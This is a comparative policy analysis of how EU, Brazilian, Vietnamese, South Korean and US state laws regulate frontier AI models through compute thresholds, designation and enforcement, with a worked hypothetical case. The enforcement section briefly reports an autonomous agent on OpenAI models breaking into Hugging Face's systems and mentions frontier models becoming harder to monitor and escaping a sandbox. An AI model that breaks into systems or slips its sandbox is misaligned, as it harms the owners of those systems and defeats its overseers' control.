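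No company has to sign the code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, that X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta hasn't signed. Mistral signed even though France had argued on behalf of such companies two years before.

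The EU's code of practice is voluntary, like Canada's, but it has a statute behind it. Meta didn't sign the EU code, but it has the same legal duties as OpenAI, which did, and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way. Signing mostly saves a company from having to devise its own method, and doesn't guarantee that the company complies.

The most demanding obligations rest largely on what developers report about themselves, which is a weakness. Three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made this criticism in an open letter to EU leaders, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute publishes. The signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute and test results itself. That seems right, particularly for compute, because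 a developer that understated its figure might never enter the category that carries these obligations.

### From a model to a high-risk system

The list of high-risk uses still matters when somebody builds a product. A company that makes a recruitment tool from another company's model, for example, is the developer of a high-risk system, so it will have to manage risks, check its data and allow for human oversight. It can't do this well if it knows nothing about the model.

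Article 53 makes a model's developer supply documentation to companies that build tools on the model. Under Article 25, the developer and the toolmaker must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the toolmaker needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added the words "AI model" to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. Since 31 July, a toolmaker that believes a model's developer has broken the model rules has been able to complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

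A company can also become the developer of a high-risk system by accident. Under another part of Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the developer's duties. The original developer must then help with documentation and testing, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. Most developers of general assistants will presumably add such a prohibition to their terms, which leaves the customer with all the duties and little help.

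### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It barely changed the rules for models.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
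| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for models, which legislators added last, are therefore in force before the rules for high-risk uses, around which the Commission designed the Act. For now, the EU regulates frontier models more actively than hiring software. Before the amendment passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect powers over model developers.

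The only change to the model chapter concerns codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the amendment's preamble, codes have limited legal effect anyway. Developers can still rely on the existing Code, so the change makes little practical difference.

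Outside that chapter, the amendment gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more power over *systems*. The Office alone now supervises any system developed by the same corporate group as its underlying model, with some exceptions, such as AI in critical infrastructure. It can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only within the EU. These powers come from the rules on systems, so they would be more useful for inspecting OpenAI's chatbot than for inspecting a model that OpenAI had not yet put into a product.

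Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned anyone from marketing a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The ban doesn't depend on the developer's intentions, so it covers general image generators that weren't designed for this. Legislators can therefore base a prohibition on what a system can do, as Wyatt Tessari L'Allié had asked Canada to do for self-replication, although self-replication is much harder to define.

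### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that it can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, but that the AI Office prefers to try informal "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers.

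The AI Office used one of those powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Developers can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

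In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Soares describes this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

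These are good questions, but the open letter calls on the Commission to go beyond them, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The AI Office may not have enough people. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Touzet thinks the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense when more than 30 companies haven't published a summary of their data. The rules for carrying out evaluations were also still in draft when Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described them.

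The AI Office also faces political pressure, because most of the developers it would need to fine are American. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. The office's willingness to use its powers is therefore at least as uncertain as its legal authority.

### The hypothetical case under EU law

The larger hypothetical model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, 30 times the threshold. It is a general-purpose model, and the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

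During the three months of internal use in the United States, the Act does little. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, the Commission expects developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company that plans to sell in Europe would be wise to notify the Commission before the three months begin, though it could argue that it isn't yet a provider under the Act. A company that never intends to sell there probably has no duty at all.

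The EU AI Act applies to the company once it sells access to Europeans, wherever it is based. By then, it must have evaluated the model, reduced systemic risks and secured the model against theft. The assistant must tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

The EU also handles the customer who looks for weaknesses in a power company's software much better than the simplest use-based law does. The Act still doesn't list this use as high-risk or give the customer any particular duty. But cyberattack is one of the four risks in the Code, so the developer should have tested for this ability before the sale and added safeguards. AIDA's amended text would have reached a similar result with less detailed rules.

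An employer in France that uses the agent to rank job applicants has probably changed the agent's purpose and taken on the duties of the developer of a high-risk system. Those duties don't start until December 2027, and they don't apply to a system already in use by then unless somebody significantly changes its design. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

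Training the small open-weight model took 5×10^24 FLOP, half the threshold for systemic risk but 50 times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model. Its developer needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the licence qualifies as free and open, the model chapter requires almost nothing else. The chapter does not require the developer to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack. The Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk if it proved unusually capable, but by then thousands of people might have downloaded it.

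The Act requires suppliers to make a written agreement with builders of high-risk systems. It exempts suppliers of open-source tools, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. So if a small company in Poland downloads an American developer's open-source general-purpose model and turns it into a recruitment tool, it apparently needs an agreement with that developer, even if the two have never been in contact. A standard licence might be enough, but the Act doesn't settle this.

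### Brazil: systemic risk without a threshold

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 follows the EU's basic design. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee in 2025. If the deputies change the text, the Senate has to consider it again.

The Senate's text bans some uses as excessively risky and sets stricter duties for a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring and medical diagnosis. It also has a section on general-purpose and generative AI. Like the amended AIDA, it defines general-purpose AI as a kind of system, but it specifies that the system is based on a model trained on large-scale data and can do many tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for.

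The developer of such a system must carry out a preliminary assessment of its foreseeable uses and possible systemic risk. If the developer finds systemic risk, it must describe the model, document its tests, record the risks it could not remove and publish a summary of the training data before commercial release. These duties resemble the EU's but involve more paperwork and less testing for named dangers.

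Brazil's bill differs most from the EU AI Act in what triggers its rules on systemic risk. It has no compute threshold above which a model is presumed to pose such a risk. It defines systemic risk in terms of significant negative effects on fundamental rights, and the developer first judges whether its model meets that definition. The hypothetical developer could conclude that its large model poses no systemic risk, and the regulator would have to prove it wrong. A cyberattack on a power grid would surely affect people's rights, but a developer thinking mainly about discrimination and privacy might not check whether its model could enable one.

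The Brazilian assessment, however, does not depend on compute. If the small open-weight model became part of a general-purpose system, its developer would have to consider systemic risk even though the model falls below the EU's threshold. The assessment could identify an efficient but dangerous model that the EU missed, if the developer was honest and careful. Fines can reach R$50 million per violation or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil.

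### Vietnam: back to systems

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Suppliers of systems already in use have at least a year to adapt. Vietnam borrowed the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk, but its law has no counterpart to the EU's chapter on models with systemic risk.

The law divides AI *systems* into three risk levels. High-risk systems could cause significant damage to life, health, people's rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. The supplier classifies its own system before putting it into use and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology if it is medium-risk or high-risk.

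The reference to national security is broad enough to cover a frontier agent that can break into computers, whatever purpose its supplier states. In practice, much depends on the list of high-risk systems that the prime minister issues. If the list names only uses, the hypothetical assistant and agent will probably count as medium-risk, and their supplier will mainly have to disclose that they are AI. AIDA's 2022 text left the same uncertainty.

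The internal model in the United States would be outside the practical reach of Vietnam's law, as it is in Brazil. It is less clear whether the law covers the small model. Its definition of a developer includes someone who trains a model, but classification and notification apply to systems, so the model's parameters alone may have no risk level until somebody builds a product with them. The EU avoided this problem by giving models their own chapter in the AI Act, which a country copying only the risk levels would leave out.

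## Setting a compute threshold, and South Korea's frontier clause

Brazil's bill and Vietnam's law let developers classify their own systems, so a developer that underestimates its system may escape the strictest duties. A compute threshold leaves less room for underestimation because it depends on a number that developers need to plan training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. South Korea set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, but added two conditions that bring back much of the uncertainty about which systems are covered.

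### How to calculate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. To process a token, a model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. During training, the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

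| | Large hypothetical model | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10^12 (a trillion) | 4×10^10 (40 billion) |
| Training tokens | 5×10^13 (50 trillion) | 2×10^13 (20 trillion) |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 3×10^26 FLOP | 6 × 4×10^10 × 2×10^13 = 4.8×10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with 10^25 | 30 times the threshold | 48% of the threshold |
| Compared with 10^26 | 3 times the threshold | 4.8% of the threshold |

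The formula covers the main training run. Developers often continue training afterwards by having the model attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and they may use other models to write some of the training text. A law has to specify whether the compute used for these steps counts. Including it makes no difference for the large model, which is already far above both thresholds, but it could determine whether a model at 9×10^25 FLOP crosses one.

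Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second, and the length of the run in seconds. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, training the large model takes about 87 days on 100,000 chips, and training the small one takes about 70 days on 2,000 chips.

### The case for compute

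The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell months in advance whether a model will exceed it, because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training. A use-based law doesn't apply until somebody puts the model to a listed use, and a law based on tested ability can't apply until there is a model to test.

Large training runs are also hard to hide completely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that they need a lot of power and equipment, and that cloud companies already record how long customers use their chips for billing. Software that analyses signals such as power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested this software against a developer that disguises its training, and it becomes less accurate when a developer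 divides the work among several cloud companies.

A high threshold also spares small companies. At $2 per chip-hour, the main training run would cost about $420 million for the large hypothetical model and $7 million for the small one. A company that sells a translation tool built on somebody else's model would be far below 10^26 FLOP, so it would avoid the duties that Canada's amended AIDA might have imposed on it.

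Regulators still depend heavily on what developers tell them. Ansari compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported compute. This matters less for a model at 30 times the threshold than for one just below it, where a small accounting choice can remove all the safety duties.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that only the leading companies exceed today could soon cover many ordinary models. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

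### How capable models fall below the line

Growth in compute pushes more models over a threshold, but better methods let developers build capable models below it. If new methods cut the compute needed for the large model's abilities to a quarter, a new model with the same abilities would take 7.5×10^25 FLOP. The EU's presumption would still apply to it, but it would fall below South Korea's threshold.

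Alibaba's QwQ-32B is a real example. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, listed it among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. It has about 32 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 520 trillion to reach 10^26. The second figure is more than ten times what the large hypothetical model used, so QwQ-32B was almost certainly far below South Korea's threshold.

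Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, is another way to get a capable model with less training compute. Suppose the large hypothetical model wrote half of the small model's training text, or 10 trillion tokens. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this would take 2×10^25 FLOP, about four times as much as training the small model. The small model exceeds the EU's threshold only if these operations count toward its training compute.

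Developers can also build on existing models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold. Three of them use existing models. A developer can fine-tune a model (train it a little further), reuse some of its components or expand it into a larger one. A law can limit this by counting the compute that went into the original model. However, a company that downloads an open-weight model may not know that figure, and counting it doesn't help when the original was small, like the small hypothetical model.

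The fourth way is to use more compute when people run the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 this way. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but no rule about training compute can count the compute used after training. The user has to pay for that extra compute each time, which is expensive for a service with millions of customers but not for a criminal group that needs one working attack.

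### How many models exceed the thresholds

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. In 2024 the European Commission said only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, the category that starts at 10^25 FLOP. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) cites the March 2026 version of a database by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 3.8×10^26. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, warns that such figures are speculative. But the two models would fall below the 10^26 threshold only if Epoch AI had overestimated GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of nearly four and Grok 4's by a factor of five.

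OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If the largest training runs have doubled in compute every six months from that model's level, they passed 10^27 FLOP in late 2025. This is only an extrapolation, and developers may have put more of their compute into other uses, such as running models. But it suggests several companies have probably passed 10^26 FLOP by now.

### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise legislators to decide first what a threshold should achieve. They also recommend having a way to replace the measure, not just change the number, when it stops working. The main alternatives to compute also have problems.

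| Trigger | Evidence a regulator needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | Access to the model, good tests and people able to run them | The tests can miss an ability that users discover later |
| Relative performance | Current test results for all the leading models | A dangerous model drops out once competitors improve |
| Development cost | Audited accounts and a rule on which costs count | Prices fall, and companies can move costs between projects |
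| Company revenue | Company accounts | It misses a new developer with no sales and includes rich companies with harmless models |
| Official designation | Evidence about a particular model and enough staff to assess it | The decision may come too late, or never for political reasons |

A law that used tested capability to decide which models it covers would most closely match what worries people about frontier systems. It could apply to any model that can find and exploit serious software flaws, however little compute its developer used. But someone would have to test every model to find out which ones the law covers, and a translation company would reasonably object to paying for tests on biological weapons. The law can solve this by using a compute threshold to select the models that need testing, then using the test results to determine what else the developer must do.

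Brundage and colleagues define the frontier as performance at most a year behind that of the best models. A law that used this definition would not need amending when the technology improved, because the standard would rise with the best models. However, the regulator would need to know what those models can do, including the ones that companies use only internally, and would have to choose the tests. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else could be at the frontier on one ranking and far behind on another.

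Cost is easier for a court to understand than FLOP, and it has much the same advantages. But it depends on prices as well as the model. If the price of renting a chip fell from $2 an hour to $1, training the large hypothetical model would cost $210 million instead of $420 million, although the model would be no safer. A developer that owns its chips may also have some freedom to decide how much of their cost to assign to each model.

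Revenue is useful for deciding who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. A laboratory might have a very capable model and no customers, as the hypothetical developer does with its new model during the three months of internal use. Officials could designate such a model if they knew about it. Designation is also the only one of these triggers that can add a single unusual model without changing the rules for everyone else, which is why the EU combines it with a compute threshold.

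Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are a useful first filter but not enough by themselves. That seems right. A law could use a compute threshold to decide who must notify the regulator and run tests, and use designation to add efficient models that fall below it. South Korea instead used extra conditions to exclude models above the threshold.

### South Korea's three categories

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Canada's AIDA influenced it, and the term "high-impact AI" came from the Canadian bill, according to Park. The chairman of one parliamentary committee compared passing the Korean act to driving off "with the passenger doors open", since members could fix its faults later.

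The Act has separate rules for three kinds of AI.

**High-impact AI** is the category based on use. A system qualifies if it could seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, criminal investigation, public services, school assessment and decisions about people such as hiring and lending. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

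**Generative AI** produces text, images, sound or video. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses AI and mark its output. A realistic fake, for example, needs a label that people can recognise.

**High-performance AI** is the frontier category. It starts at 10^26 FLOP and carries safety duties.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has interpreted the high-impact category narrowly. At a briefing on 20 January, its head of AI policy, Kim Kyeong-man, said the category covers only systems that work without human intervention, as ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) reports. He said it excludes tools that recommend job applicants if a person makes the final choice. His most likely example of a covered system was a highly autonomous car.

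The lawyer Lee Geun-woo is more cautious. In a column published in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), he argues that a company can't safely rely on a human signature if its staff just copy the AI's ranking. His reading fits the purpose of human oversight better, while the ministry's would exempt most hiring software.

The Act also makes it hard to tell who has the duties. It regulates "AI business operators", a term that covers both companies that develop AI and companies that use it to provide products or services. Park gives the example of an employer that buys hiring software from a reseller. Under the ministry's guidelines, the developer and the reseller have the duties, while the employer counts as a "user" whom they must protect. The Act offers very little to a job applicant whom the employer rejects, whereas in the EU the employer would have duties towards that applicant.

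This was still causing trouble in November, when 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* criticism that the Act leaves unclear who must do what. The Act also lacks adequate procedures for determining responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system causes an accident while acting on its own.

### The frontier clause

Article 32 requires the provider of a high-performance system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results to the minister. The government introduced these safety duties with loss of control in mind, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. That is a more ambitious purpose than anything in Canada's chatbot bill. But Article 32 doesn't name any dangers, whereas the EU's Code of Practice names four that developers must always examine.

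The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The ministry chose 10^26 FLOP partly because the United States had used it, although President Trump had revoked the American order a year before the decree took effect. Under the final decree, as Park describes it, a system has to meet three conditions:

1. its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
2. it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
3. its level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

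The second condition is sensible because it could exempt an old model that used a lot of compute but is no longer near the frontier. Similarly, a developer in the EU can argue that its model is an exception.

The third condition is odd because the duty to assess risks applies only to systems that are already risky enough. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help with a cyberattack could argue in good faith that it knows of no such risk. The ministry could answer that a plausible danger is enough, because the condition uses the word "could". The EU avoids this dispute by presuming that a model above its threshold is covered unless the developer proves otherwise.

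The extra conditions also do not extend coverage to models below 10^26 FLOP. The law firm Baker Botts described earlier drafts as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which might have allowed the government to add an efficient model below it. If a system must now meet all three conditions, the government no longer has that option.

Many details are in ministerial notices and nonbinding guidelines. Park thinks the safety guideline imposes duties that are too broad and ambiguous. Korea's AI Safety Institute was responsible for preparing that guideline, so the country's frontier rules at least have a connection to its technical experts, which Canada's chatbot bill lacks.

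### Penalties and the grace period

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. This is hardly a penalty for a frontier developer, since training the large hypothetical model might cost 20,000 times as much. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government prefers to order a company to correct a violation and fine it only if it ignores the order. Park and the law firm Cooley both mention the power to suspend a service, which is much more serious because losing the Korean market could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

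For now, the ministry is barely using these powers. It announced a grace period that runs until at least January 2027, and it may extend it. Until then, it plans to advise companies through a support desk and investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee points out that the government suspended the sanctions but not the duties. A company that ignores Article 32 is therefore already breaking the law, if the law covers its system.

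### Whether any model qualifies

The government has said the clause doesn't cover any current models. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the 10^26 standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon. At the January briefing, Kim said again that no AI anywhere met the criteria. He said the ministry would consider several conditions together, including compute and the level of technology, and that the clause was a precaution against much more powerful future systems.

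The statement about Korean models is well supported, since Park also found none at this level. The statement about foreign models was doubtful even in January. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 had been on the market for months, and Epoch AI's estimates put both well above 10^26 FLOP. The ministry may have had different figures, but the press reports of its statements include no calculation.

The ministry could also have meant that these models failed the other two conditions. GPT-4.5 was nearly a year old by then, so it was perhaps no longer state of the art, but this is harder to say about every model on the market. Kyunghyang Shinmun also reported the government as saying that no model in the world had reached the standard, which sounds like a claim about compute as well.

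The claim is even harder to defend in late 2026. A model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos surely uses state-of-the-art technology and could affect many people's safety. Anthropic may not have offered Mythos in South Korea, and the model's training compute isn't public. But two models from 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so it would be surprising if none of the leading models on sale today did. At least one of them probably meets all three conditions, so "no model qualifies" is no longer a reliable description of the law's coverage.

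The Korea Herald also reports that officials called the frontier duties a world first. This is true only if one leaves out the EU, where duties for models with systemic risk began in August 2025.

### The objections and the ministry's reply

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wants South Korea to drop the threshold. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), written when the decree was still a draft, argues that compute measures the resources a developer used, not what happens when people use the model. It adds that a threshold that suits language models might miss a powerful vision model, that fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous with little extra compute, and that faster chips and better algorithms quickly make any threshold obsolete.

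These are good arguments against using compute to measure danger, but weaker ones against using it to decide which developers should check for danger. A tax authority may audit large companies more often without believing that they all cheat. Article 32 requires developers to assess risks, and a developer that finds few risks should have little more to do.

ITIF would have the AI Safety Institute test models after companies deploy them, track accidents and publish the results. South Korea should probably do this anyway, because models can behave differently in a hospital than in a laboratory. But it can't replace duties that apply before deployment, because it would come too late for an open-weight model or one stolen before release.

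Korean companies raised a similar objection on the day the Act took effect, according to ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026). One industry source said a model above 10^26 FLOP isn't necessarily dangerous to society. Another complained that nobody knew how the government would judge a model's risk, and that this could discourage companies from developing AI. The ministry replied that compute was only one tool for anticipating future risks and not an absolute standard.

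This reply addresses the first complaint but makes the second one worse. If compute doesn't decide whether the law applies, a developer above the threshold needs to know what does, and ZDNet Korea reports that the ministry had not offered another standard. The ministry could fix this by publishing the tests it would use for the third condition. Until then, the threshold loses its main advantage, which is letting developers tell in advance whether the law applies.

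Park argues that the compute a model uses when it runs now matters to its abilities as much as the compute used to train it, so he wants the government to reconsider the threshold. He has unusual inside knowledge as a member of the presidential council that told the ministry to revise the Act, but he also prefers rules for particular industries to a general AI law, and the ministry partly funded his study. The evidence supports him on this point. The decree's extra conditions don't solve the problem, because they can only exempt models that used a lot of training compute, not add one that used little but reasons for a long time.

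Park's other proposals would narrow the Act. The council asked the ministry to exclude general-purpose models explicitly from the high-impact category, and Park agrees. The exclusion would be reasonable if the frontier clause worked well, because the developer of a general assistant can't supervise every employer that uses it. But if the ministry also maintains that no model meets the frontier conditions, the developer of a general-purpose model could have only labelling duties.

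Civil society groups think the Act is already too weak. Kim Ha-na of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the Act should protect people affected by AI and ban some kinds of AI, as the EU does.

### The hypothetical case in South Korea

The Act regulates companies that develop and provide AI, so the developer probably has no duties for its new model during the three months of internal use in the United States. Once the developer sells access in South Korea, the Act applies even if it has no office there. The developer must appoint a local agent if it exceeds any one of several thresholds, including 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or an average of a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation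 to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

ITIF objects that the agent requirement singles out foreign companies. But a Korean company already has an address where the ministry can find it, so the difference in treatment seems fair. The revenue and user thresholds determine only which foreign companies need an agent, not whether a model falls under the safety duties.

The public assistant and the agent both count as generative AI, so the developer has to tell users that they are and mark the output. The model behind them took three times the threshold compute and is state of the art, so whether the safety duties apply depends on the third condition. An agent that can break into a power company's systems could clearly endanger lives, so the ministry would have a good case that the model meets this condition. If the duties apply, the developer must assess this risk and report to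 the minister, even though searching for software flaws isn't a high-impact use.

**A Korean employer ranks job applicants with the agent.** Hiring is one of the ten high-impact areas. If a manager makes the final decision, the ministry probably wouldn't consider the system high-impact. If the agent rejects people automatically, the system may be high-impact. The ministry's guidelines treat the employer as a user, so the duties could fall on an American developer that has never heard of the employer. The guidelines don't settle whether a general-purpose model is exempt.

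The small open-weight model was trained with 4.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute threshold for the safety duties. It would still be far below the threshold if someone fine-tuned it for hacking, so the decree's other two conditions would not matter, however dangerous the result was.

### Bills to add designation

Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from twelve members led by Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. This bill would apply to the hypothetical agent because it is an agent, so nobody would need to calculate its compute.

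Another bill, from ten members led by Kim Seong-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that powerful models have made such threats real and that the Act lacks adequate safety rules for them, although Article 32 had been in force for more than six months when they introduced the bill. Designation could cover a model that turned out to be good at hacking but was too small to meet the compute threshold. But officials would first have to find out about that ability, and for an open-weight model that might happen after its release.

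## Checking when, where and to whom the duties apply

A law may use listed uses, compute thresholds or official designation to define which models it covers. Even when that definition includes a frontier model, the law can fail to regulate it because the duties start only when the developer sells the model, bind the wrong company or apply only within the country. Four tests reveal most of these gaps: one each for training and internal use, the release of open weights, developers abroad, and exemptions.

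This comparison includes two US state laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CSIS, both are aimed at developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. In California, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must still publish a short transparency report and report incidents, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

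| Law | Training and internal use | Open weights | Developers abroad | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed: the Act excludes testing before sale, but the Code covers a model's whole life | Full safety duties above the threshold, few below it | Covered once they sell in the EU | Scientific research; systems solely for military or security purposes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably nothing until a company provides AI to others | No special rule | Covered if they affect the Korean market or users | AI solely for defence or national security |
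| Canada's AIDA as amended (never passed) | Almost nothing before sale | A bare file escapes nearly all duties | Covered when they sell into Canada | Federal bodies; AI under the control of defence and intelligence chiefs |
| California's SB 53 | Regular reports on internal use; incident reports | No exemption | No clause on location | Risks from lawful federal activity |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Incident reports can concern unreleased models | No exemption | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | University research |

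### Training and internal use

Of the laws in the table now in force, only SB 53 has duties written for the hypothetical developer's three months of internal use. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and violations can cost up to $1 million each. The summaries are due every three months by default, so the hypothetical developer might file its first just as it starts selling the model. A laboratory with a very capable model but little revenue would not have to file one.

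SB 53 also sets no standard for the assessment. Companies must explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the state can't require them to test for anything in particular. So California learns what a developer believes about its internal model, which is more than most governments know.

EU law is less clear. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but staff who use a model to write the company's software aren't testing it. Ansari cites an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who found that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, such as one for systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research.

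Recital 97, however, excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a product on sale may well be essential to that product. But the hypothetical staff work in the United States, and a company's own use of a system counts under the Act only if it takes place in the EU. The developer would probably have no duties during the three months unless it also used the model in the EU, for example in a Dublin office.

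Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised more, since its safety commitments cover a model's whole life, including development. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, also says the rules cover a model's life cycle. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to a model that the Act leaves out. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out what the duties on internal deployment would mean in practice while a model is running.

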